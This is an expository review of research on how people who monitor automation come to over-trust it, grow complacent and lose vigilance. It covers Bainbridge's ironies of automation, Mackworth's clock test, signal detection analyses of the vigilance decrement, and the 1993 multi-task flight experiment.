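# Over-trust, complacency and vigilance decline in people who monitor automation, and the effect of workload

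## What it means to monitor an automated system

Automation is a machine or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, a controller keeps a chemical tank at the right level, and a program marks suspicious patches on a mammogram. A person, such as a pilot, radiologist or programmer, usually supervises the automation, and researchers call that person the operator. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation does its task correctly. An automation failure is any occasion on which it misses an event, gives a wrong output or acts wrongly, even if nothing has broken.

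Operators of very reliable machines tend to check them less and so miss some failures. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades investigating why this happens and how much it matters.

### From doing the task to watching it

An operator in a chemical plant might have to keep the liquid in a tank two metres deep. Working by hand, she reads the level and turns a pump up or down. If the tank springs a leak, she finds out quickly, because the pump setting that held the level an hour ago no longer holds it. If the plant then installs a controller that reads the level and sets the pump speed, her remaining duties are to notice when the equipment goes wrong and then to take over or call someone who can.

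Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, described the same change in airliners, where the pilot was becoming "a monitor and supervisor". They thought tests were still needed to show whether someone who only watches detects failures better or worse than someone who is also steering.

But they had reasons to worry. One accident they described happened near Miami in December 1972. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preparing to land on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. While the autopilot flew the aircraft at 2,000 feet, the captain and first officer pulled out the light fitting to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back together. Meanwhile the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The instruments showed the descent, an altitude chime sounded, and a radar operator in Miami asked an ambiguous question, but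 the crew flew into the ground without noticing that they had left 2,000 feet.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned such worries into a general argument. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

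Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. Designers make errors too, and those errors stay in the plant. The designer also automates only what he knows how to automate, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody may have thought much about. These tasks are mostly monitoring the system and taking over from it, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

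Taking over from an automated controller requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. After years of monitoring a controller, a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one. She also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators don't have that time in an emergency, and they need more skill than usual because something unusual is probably wrong.

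Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She relied on experiments on vigilance, the readiness to detect rare and unpredictable signals over a long period. "Impossible" overstates their results, which showed a partial fall in detection, but her practical point still holds. If a plant adds an alarm, someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators who are made to keep a log can write down numbers without taking them in.

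Another of her objections applies even to an operator who never gets bored. The plant installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator must now judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not know what acceptable results are.

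A good controller can also mask a fault. Suppose the tank starts to leak slowly. The controller speeds up the pump, the level stays at two metres, and the main display looks normal until the pump reaches full speed. Only the flow meter on the pump's outlet would have shown the leak. Bainbridge called this camouflage and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Wiener and Curry gave the example of a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before it recovered.

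*Ironies of Automation* contains no experiment, and some of its evidence is anecdote, such as the plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual, but its argument has lasted well. Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, restates its premise that taking operators out of a system does not take human error out of it. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They worked from published and reported cases, so they could not tell how widespread the problems were. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since applied the idea to the discipline of human factors and its reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation.

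Bainbridge thought the monitor's job was one of the worst kinds because it is both very boring and very responsible. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) similarly argues that turning active controllers into passive monitors is especially troublesome when society still holds the monitor responsible for what the system does.

### What counts as complacency

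What goes wrong in such jobs is usually called complacency, but researchers have no agreed definition of it. An early definition comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of hazards from pilots, controllers and others. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", a definition repeated in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019). In 1981, Earl Wiener described it as a psychological state with a low index of suspicion. *Complacency*, on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, defines it as self-satisfaction with one's own performance together with unawareness of danger, and notes that some people in the field dispute the term altogether.

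These definitions treat complacency as a mental state, which an investigator cannot observe, and critics object that after an accident the word may only relabel the missed fault. Some psychologists have tried to measure complacency by questionnaire, as a trait that a person shows across different machines. Gawron describes a study of 40 undergraduates in which those with high scores for "complacency potential" did worse at monitoring an automated system. They also did worse at a manual tracking task, and their scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The complacency questionnaire may therefore have identified generally inattentive people rather than people whom automation makes inattentive.

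In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental literature and identified three features that let experimenters observe complacency. A person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result, usually by missing a failure or reacting to it late.

Suppose the plant's rule is to read the tank's flow meter every hour, but the operator reads it once in each eight-hour shift. A leak can start at any moment and takes three hours to overwhelm the pump. Hourly readings always catch it in time, while readings eight hours apart do so with a probability of three in eight. If a leak occurs every two years, following the rule requires about 15,000 extra readings per leak, which is why researchers dispute how often operators should check. Under Parasuraman and Manzey's definition,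 the operator's habit becomes complacency only when she fails to catch a leak in time.

### Trust, reliance and bias

The operator's skipped readings do not by themselves show that she trusts the controller too much. Gawron quotes researchers who use "complacency" and "over-trust" as synonyms, but Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give good reasons to distinguish the two ideas. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Our operator's trust is her attitude that the controller will hold the level. Her reliance is her behaviour: she leaves the tank to the controller and does not read the flow meter.

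Trust influences how much an operator relies on automation but does not fully determine it. An operator who doubts the controller may still leave it unattended for three hours because she has to deal with a burst pipe elsewhere. Another may trust it but run the pump by hand because setting up the controller takes too much effort for a short job. A missed reading is therefore poor evidence of what the operator thought of the controller.

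Over-trust means trusting automation more than its performance warrants. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration", and add that trust can be too general as well as too high. If an automatic controller works very well in steady running but poorly at start-up, an operator who has only a single overall impression of it will misjudge it at least some of the time.

Vigilance decline, which researchers call the vigilance decrement, is a fall in detection over time. Near the end of a long watch, an operator may look straight at a meter and miss a small jump of the needle that she would have caught in the first ten minutes. This can happen even if she does not trust the system and makes every required hourly check.

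Suppose the plant adds a program that diagnoses faults and recommends actions. Automation bias is using the output of such a program instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the tank leaks but the program gives no warning, so the operator does nothing even though the flow meter reads high. In a commission error, the program wrongly reports a blocked valve, and the operator shuts down the line even though every instrument shows normal flow.

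Wiener and Curry describe an accident that fits the definition of a commission error. A Texas International DC-9 was taking off from Denver, at about 150 knots, when the control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall. Airspeed and pitch readings were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. They aborted the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real. "Error" here refers to the outcome of following the machine, and a sensible person might have made the same decision.

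The boundary between complacency and automation bias is unclear. If the diagnostic program misses a leak and the operator misses it too, either term fits. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts and novices, and reported that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

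People can rely on automation too little as well as too much. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance misuse, and neglect or under-use disuse. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and when faults are rare they can far outnumber true alarms. Imagine a leak detector that tests a tank every hour, never misses a leak, and gives a false alarm on one test in a hundred. If there is one leak every two years, the operator will hear about 175 false alarms for each true one, and she will probably stop responding. A less sensitive detector would give fewer false alarms but might miss a leak. Parasuraman and Riley also described the abuse of automation, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on people, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks, and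 they thought it encouraged both misuse and disuse.

### Task load and workload

Task load is the demand that a job places on the operator, such as the number of tasks and their pace. Workload is the mental effort a particular person needs to meet that demand. Watching six tanks while a telephone rings is the same task load for a trainee and a veteran, but the trainee may be at her limit while the veteran has attention to spare. Wiener and Curry briefly acknowledged this difference when they advised designers to keep peak task demand from becoming excessive, a level that "may vary from operator to operator".

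They gave that advice to support monitoring, which generally comes second to tasks that an event forces on the operator. A ringing telephone prompts the operator to act in a way that a steady flow meter doesn't. Incident reports partly support this. Gawron cites an analysis of 143 incidents reported to NASA's scheme between 1986 and 1992, in which distraction by another task was the most frequent reason for a failure to monitor. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category. However, the reports were voluntary, and pilots may find it easier to recall being distracted than having been overconfident.

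People under high workload relied more on automation in some studies and less in others. In one set of experiments that Gawron summarises, the share of students who used an automatic aid rose from 35% under normal conditions to 50% under high workload. Bainbridge cites an older study in which operators let the computer assign the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She also mentions a case in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions himself and had to check the computer as well.

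Too little work has its own risks. Wiener and Curry associated manual control with high workload and fatigue, and automated control with boredom, complacency and loss of skill. Underload is a task load so low that attention drifts, as it might for an operator who has one tank, one reliable controller and nothing else to do all night. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both claims may be true, for different jobs or through different mechanisms, but a designer who wants the operator to read the flow meter needs to know whether to give them more or less to do.

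Three questions need separate answers. The first is why people come to check a machine less, which could be because they trust it, because they tire, or because checking is so rarely worth the effort. The second is how workload affects checking, both when people are busy and when they have little to do. The third is how less frequent checking leads to missed faults, when most of the skipped checks would have found nothing wrong.

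## Mackworth's clock test and the decline of detection over a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared on their radar screens as small blips. The operators were well trained and keen to find submarines, but they missed more blips the longer they had been watching. In 1943 the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Watching itself seemed to make the operators worse at detecting blips. Over-trust can't explain what they missed, because they had not left the search to a machine.

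### The clock test

Mackworth imitated the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white surface like the hand of a clock. It moved the same distance every second but occasionally jumped twice as far, and the observer had to report each double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, at least 99 of every 100 steps were ordinary.

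Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection was about 10 percent lower after the first half-hour, then fell more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the early 1990s. Later studies found a similar decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. This work is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention.

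Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. People who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour on watch recovered completely. Others watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting lowered their performance overall, but they improved sharply when the only message came, after an hour. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field.

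They add that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but in Shalev's account, the telephone message that worked also encouraged observers to try harder. A warning in advance failed. Mackworth used a second display to show an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and told observers to be on high alert and expect more signals then. Because the telephone call both interrupted and encouraged the observers, this experiment can't show which of the two revived them.

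### Signal detection theory

The detection rate may fall because the observer has become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or because she sees the difference as well as ever but has become less willing to report it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, complain that much vigilance research still relies on detection rate, which can't separate these causes. Researchers can separate them with signal detection theory, which also takes false alarms into account.

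Suppose an inspector watches bottles pass on a belt and rejects the cracked ones. Scratches and glare make some good bottles look cracked, and some cracks barely show. In signal detection theory, each bottle gives the inspector a weaker or stronger impression of being cracked. The strengths of these impressions form a bell curve around a low average for good bottles and another around a higher average for cracked ones. The curves overlap, so the inspector can't be right every time. She has to choose a cut-off and reject any bottle that gives a stronger impression than that.

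The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The position of her cut-off is her criterion, written c. Researchers calculate both from her hit rate, which is the share of cracked bottles she rejects, and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of good bottles she rejects:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

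Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A criterion c of 0 lies halfway between the two averages. A positive c means the inspector needs a fairly strong impression before she rejects a bottle.

In her first half-hour, the inspector sees 100 cracked bottles and 1,000 good ones. She rejects 80 of the cracked bottles and 50 of the good ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 5%. Then z(hits) is 0.84 and z(false alarms) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. In a later half-hour with the same mix of bottles, she rejects 60 cracked ones and 13 good ones. Now z(hits) is 0.25 and z(false alarms) is −2.23, so her d′ is still about 2.5, but c has risen to about 1.0. She can still tell cracked bottles from good ones just as well, but she misses twice as many cracked ones because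 she has become more reluctant to reject bottles.

### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Two studies from 1963 applied this theory to long watches and reached opposite conclusions. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity held steady. Klein and Feltmate point out, however, that the detection rate in Broadbent and Gregory's study didn't fall, so there was no decline to explain. Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor had people watch a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused for a moment. They found that sensitivity (d′) fell as the watch went on, even in a forced-choice version of the test, where reluctance to report can't lower the score because the observer has to pick an answer.

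The pace of events explained some of the disagreement. In later work with brighter flashes as signals, Jane Mackworth found a loss of sensitivity when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman, who later helped to define complacency, narrowed the conditions further. Some of his listeners had to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to detect when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute rather than 15. Hits and false alarms both fell in every group, as expected if listeners had adopted a stricter criterion.

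In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of them, a much wider range of conditions than Parasuraman had identified. But many of those losses may have come from the way sensitivity was calculated, as Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016. Observers in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, often none, which makes d′, the measure of sensitivity, unreliable.

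If an observer with a true d′ of 4 adopts a stricter criterion during a watch, her hit rate could fall from 84% to 69% and her false-alarm rate from about 13 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. In a short experiment with 75 ordinary events per block, she'll probably make no false alarms in either the early or the late block. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers substitute a small number such as 1%. They then calculate a d′ of 3.3 early in the watch and 2.8 later, so her sensitivity appears to have dropped when only her criterion has changed.

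To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues needed a task with more false alarms. They showed people words and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in easily confused lures, the names of creatures without four legs. When they analysed only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) defended the older view in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

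Jerison and Pickett raised a third possible cause in 1963. An observer may stop attending for a while because she looks away, daydreams or dozes. During a lapse she makes neither hits nor false alarms. Averaged over a block, lapses can look like a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

Separating the three possible causes of the decline requires signals of different strengths. Plotting how often people report a signal against its strength gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. A loss of sensitivity makes the slope shallower. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't attending misses even obvious signals. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared these curves for the first and last blocks of a watch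 in 99 young adults and found evidence for all three causes.

The evidence for a loss of sensitivity has since weakened. In an online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion, and only "anecdotal" evidence, meaning hardly any, of lower sensitivity. A 2023 reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different attention test also found changes in criterion and lapses but not in sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed the decline in detection to changes in criterion and lapses, not sensitivity.

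*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the new experiments. Its 356 participants judged whether two small marks were further apart than a set distance. The marks appeared 40 times a minute against flickering visual noise. The researchers chose these conditions because they ought to bring out a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified statistical model.

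McCarley and Yamani contributed to most of these studies, but not to the 2023 reanalysis or to a conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. It now seems fairly safe to say that observers become more reluctant to report signals and lapse more often, but it is doubtful that they ever become less able to see them. Klein and Feltmate, writing before the 2026 results, thought there was not enough reason to rule out a loss of sensitivity for every task, and nobody seems to have retested Jane Mackworth's pausing clock with the newer method. Lapses could explain her forced-choice result, however, since someone who wasn't watching has to guess.

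The distinction matters in a control room because a clearer dial may not help an operator who is having a lapse. She doesn't see the needle twitch at all, whereas an operator with a stricter criterion sees it and decides that it's nothing.

### Why rare signals raise the criterion

People detect a larger share of signals when signals are common. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as signals became more common, which is what a looser criterion for reporting a signal would produce.

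A careful observer ought to behave this way. If cracked bottles are rare, a faint impression of a crack probably comes from a good bottle. Suppose that missing a crack costs 20 times as much as rejecting a good bottle. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the inspector should reject a bottle only when her impression is at least this many times likelier to come from a cracked bottle than from a good one:

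(share of good bottles ÷ share of cracked bottles) ÷ 20

If one bottle in 100 is cracked, the threshold is 99 ÷ 20, or about 5. With a d′ of 2.5, the inspector catches 73% of the cracks and rejects 3% of the good bottles. If only one bottle in 1,000 is cracked, the threshold rises to about 50, and she catches 38% of the cracks and rejects about 0.25% of the good bottles. Her eyesight is the same in both factories, and each threshold is the right one given those costs. In an aircraft, where a miss might be thousands of times worse than a false alarm, a 38% detection rate would be much too low.

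Detection may decline over a watch because newcomers to a vigilance experiment expect more signals than they get, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise with frequent signals continue to detect more of them after the signals become rare. But learning can't be the whole explanation, because Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break, and they had presumably not forgotten how rare the double jumps were.

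Monitoring reliable automation is like inspecting bottles in a factory where few are cracked. The less often a machine fails, the more sensible it is for its operator to dismiss a faint sign of failure. This applies both to watching a tank and to approving an AI agent's commands.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals, and their detection declines faster, when the ordinary events between signals come quickly, even if the chance that any one event is a signal stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between them.

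### Overload, underload and opportunity cost

Signal detection theory describes what changes during a watch but doesn't explain why. Psychologists have proposed many explanations, three of which lead to different predictions about workload.

Overload theories, also called resource-depletion theories, hold that watching is hard work that uses up some limited mental resource faster than the observer can replenish it. People report stress and fatigue after a vigilance task, even if they looked idle. If these theories are right, a higher task load should make detection decline faster, and only rest should restore it.

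Underload theories attribute the decline to monotony. With so little happening, the observer's arousal drops and her attention drifts, as might happen to a driver supervising a self-driving car. On this view, a moderate increase in task load should slow the decline. Animal studies offer some evidence that arousal plays a role. Rats and jumping spiders also get worse over a long watch, and Klein and Feltmate cite experiments in which caffeine reduced the decline in spiders and stimulants reversed it in rats.

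Kurzban and colleagues proposed the opportunity-cost account, in which an observer who watches the pointer gives up the chance to think about something else. As the minutes pass with little benefit from watching, the alternatives become more attractive, and she moves some of her attention to them. On this view, the effect of a higher task load depends on how much she values each task. She may keep up or even improve on one while getting worse on another. Rewards should help even without rest, and there is evidence that they do. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe recent studies in which more motivated or interested people let their minds wander less and their performance declined less. They add that no single theory accounts for all the evidence.

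Older experiments on task load gave contradictory results. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their detection fell from the first signal, as an overload theorist would expect. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demands helped only up to a rather low level, beyond which they did harm. Detection can therefore be poor even when it doesn't decline, so a designer who adds tasks to keep an operator alert has to look at both the average detection rate and its trend over the watch.

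Rann and Almor (2025) tried to compare the three theories directly in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. Across two experiments, 123 people watched letters on a screen and pressed a foot pedal for every letter except X. The letters came in runs with gaps of one, two or four seconds, and a session lasted about 12 minutes. In a second session, participants did the letter task again while using a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target. The second experiment dropped the two-second gap and let people practice steering on its own.

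Rann and Almor reasoned that overload should cause a decline at the fast pace and underload a decline at the slow pace. If opportunity cost mattered, performance on the two tasks should diverge. In the second experiment, participants doing both tasks responded more and more slowly to letters at the slow pace but not at the fast one, which fits underload. Their hits at the fast pace rose slightly and then fell, which fits overload. Their steering got steadily worse, by about the same amount at both paces. In the first experiment, responses slowed at every pace.

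Rann and Almor conclude that all three mechanisms are at work. That may be true, but with so many measures, nearly any pattern would have matched one theory or another. They infer the role of opportunity cost from the way people seemed to favour some parts of the job over others, and they didn't measure mind-wandering. The task was also very different from a long watch for rare signals. People had to press the pedal for 80% of the letters, and they did so correctly more than 98% of the time, which left little room for a decline in detection. Because everyone did the letter task alone first and then with steering, the experiments can't show how adding a second task affects vigilance. A laboratory flight task from 1993 is more informative about competing tasks.

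### Feedback, breaks and planted signals

Rest breaks helped in Mackworth's first experiments, and they needn't be long. In another early study that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the watch went on, they detected fewer double jumps and responded to the light more slowly. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

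Feedback offers a way to test the theories as well as a remedy. A score gives people information but no extra rest, so it shouldn't stop the decline if the cause is that resources run out. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested this in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. In their first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash by at about one a second for nine minutes. They pressed a key for each zero and ignored the letter D, whether it faced forwards or backwards. Everyone had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, when half of them saw their accuracy for the last block and the other half saw only a countdown.

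The hit rate fell by about three percentage points per block without feedback and by less than one with it. Some of the difference came from a jump in performance after people saw their first score, but a smaller benefit remained when the researchers left out the first block. A second experiment with 99 students lasted twice as long and gave a similar result, although the feedback group declined somewhat.

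In a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, feedback made no difference. Robison and colleagues noticed that these students had scored much higher on reasoning tests than the earlier participants. When the researchers combined the data, they found that feedback helped low scorers most and high scorers hardly at all. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the third experiment also took place in a different setting, so the explanation needs to be tested in a new study.

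Robison and colleagues take their results as evidence against depletion, since both groups had the same pauses but only the group given feedback kept up its performance. They acknowledge that feedback may instead persuade people to use more of a shrinking supply of mental resources. They found no sign that feedback made people feel more motivated. They suspect that people don't notice their performance slipping, and that seeing a score helps them recognize when to make more effort. In some older experiments even false feedback helped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need accurate information about themselves.

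Feedback is harder to give outside the laboratory. An experimenter knows when every signal occurred, but nobody in a control room can tell an operator about a fault that everyone missed. One solution is to plant artificial signals. In airport baggage screening, software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. The planted images also make threats seem more common.

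We can roughly estimate the second effect with signal detection theory. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2.5, real threats are very rare, and planted images raise the apparent rate of threats from one bag in 1,000 to one in 100. If she weighs misses and false alarms as the bottle inspector did, and can't tell planted threats from real ones, she'll catch 73% of threats instead of 38%. She'll also stop about 29 harmless bags in every 1,000 instead of two or three, so the airport will need more staff to search them. The experiments on signal frequency support the direction of both changes, but the benefit depends on how closely the planted images resemble real threats. If screeners learn to spot a quirk in how the software draws guns, they'll score well without getting better at finding real ones.

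## The 1993 flight-task experiment: missed faults when other tasks compete

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who had one task and no automation, a pilot usually has several tasks, some of which are automated. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simplified version of a pilot's work and counted the automation failures they caught. Until then, most of the evidence for complacency had come from accidents and incident reports.

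### Three tasks on one screen

The first of the two experiments used 24 adults, none of them pilots. They worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that shows several cockpit-like tasks in separate windows of one screen. In one window they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre, and in another they switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. They did both tasks by hand throughout.

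Automation handled the third task, monitoring four engine gauges for temperature and pressure. The pointers normally wavered around the middle of their scales. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of them shifted away from the middle, indicating an engine fault. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, the light stayed green, and the operator had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. If the operator didn't respond in time, the fault cleared by itself and the researchers scored a miss.

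*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report of the experiment, gives the exact reliability levels. Half of the constant-reliability group had automation that always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in each ten-minute block, leaving two for the operator. The other half had automation that always caught 9 of the 16 (56.25%), leaving seven. For the variable-reliability group, the automation alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone did twelve blocks in four half-hour sessions. For the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown.

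Before the first session, participants practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters then told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel, because the automation would watch the gauges. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

Parasuraman and his colleagues varied the pattern of reliability because of an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view becomes harder to change if the device always behaves the same way. She called this "premature cognitive commitment". The researchers therefore predicted that people would check a machine with constant reliability less than one whose reliability varied, even if both failed equally often on average.

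### How many failures people caught

Operators caught 33% of the automation failures when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. When the automation shut down at the end, the constant-reliability group improved but did not reach the other group's level.

The faults were not especially hard to see. People who did all three tasks by hand detected about 75% of them, according to Morrison (1993) in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of papers from the same research programme. In the second experiment, 16 people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

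So people monitored poorly only when the automation's reliability was constant and they also had other tasks to do. The vigilance experiments found that people catch a larger share of signals when signals are common. Parasuraman and colleagues were therefore surprised to find no significant difference, within the constant-reliability group, between people who had seven failures per block and those who had two. But with only about six people on each side, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

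Later studies did find that the level of reliability matters. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people using a newer version of the same program monitored worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people at three constant levels of reliability and found the most complacency at the highest level. These results fit the vigilance research better than the 1993 result does, and the 120-person study deserves more weight than a comparison of a dozen people.

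### An earlier experiment that found almost no effect

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for the same kind of complacency and largely failed to find it. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a label showed each aircraft's altitude. The students had to report any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which they could find only by continually comparing the labels.

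Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these pairs. The aid missed two, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end. The 20 students with the aid caught these two pairs in 35 of 40 chances, and the 20 without it caught them in 36 of 40.

The one sign of complacency came at the first failure, when students with the aid took 28 seconds on average to notice the pair, against 14 seconds for those without it. At the second failure the times were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was not significant. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the gap to grow as people came to depend on the aid, but it shrank. By Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, the first delay counts as complacency, though it was mild and short-lived.

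The two experiments also gave people very different amounts of time to respond. A pair of aircraft stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, while a fault on the flight task lasted ten. With a ten-second limit on the radar task, many of the 35 catches and many of the 36 would have been misses. The difference between the two studies therefore comes partly from the scoring.

Thackray and Touchstone thought their instructions explained the result. They had told the students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of the job, and in their experience students took such simulations seriously. The 1993 experimenters, by contrast, told people to concentrate on something else. The radar task gave students a second reason to keep reading the labels, because three Xs occasionally replaced an altitude and the aid gave no help with those. Even a student who trusted the aid completely would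 have had to scan the same numbers.

But the simplest difference is that the radar students only had to monitor. The second 1993 experiment supports this explanation because it kept the first experiment's gauges and reliability levels and removed only the tracking and fuel tasks.

### Where the attention goes

The multiple-task account of complacency starts from this difference. An operator with several tasks has to divide her attention among them. The target drifts away as soon as she neglects the joystick, but neglecting the gauges usually has no effect because the automation deals with most faults. She therefore moves attention from the gauges to the manual tasks, which some researchers regard as a sensible choice.

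A small change in how often operators check the gauges could produce the 1993 figures. If a fault shifts a pointer for ten seconds, and an operator always recognises the shift when she looks, then glancing every 30 seconds lets her catch a third of the faults that the automation misses, and glancing every 12 seconds lets her catch five in six. These are close to the rates for constant and variable reliability, respectively.

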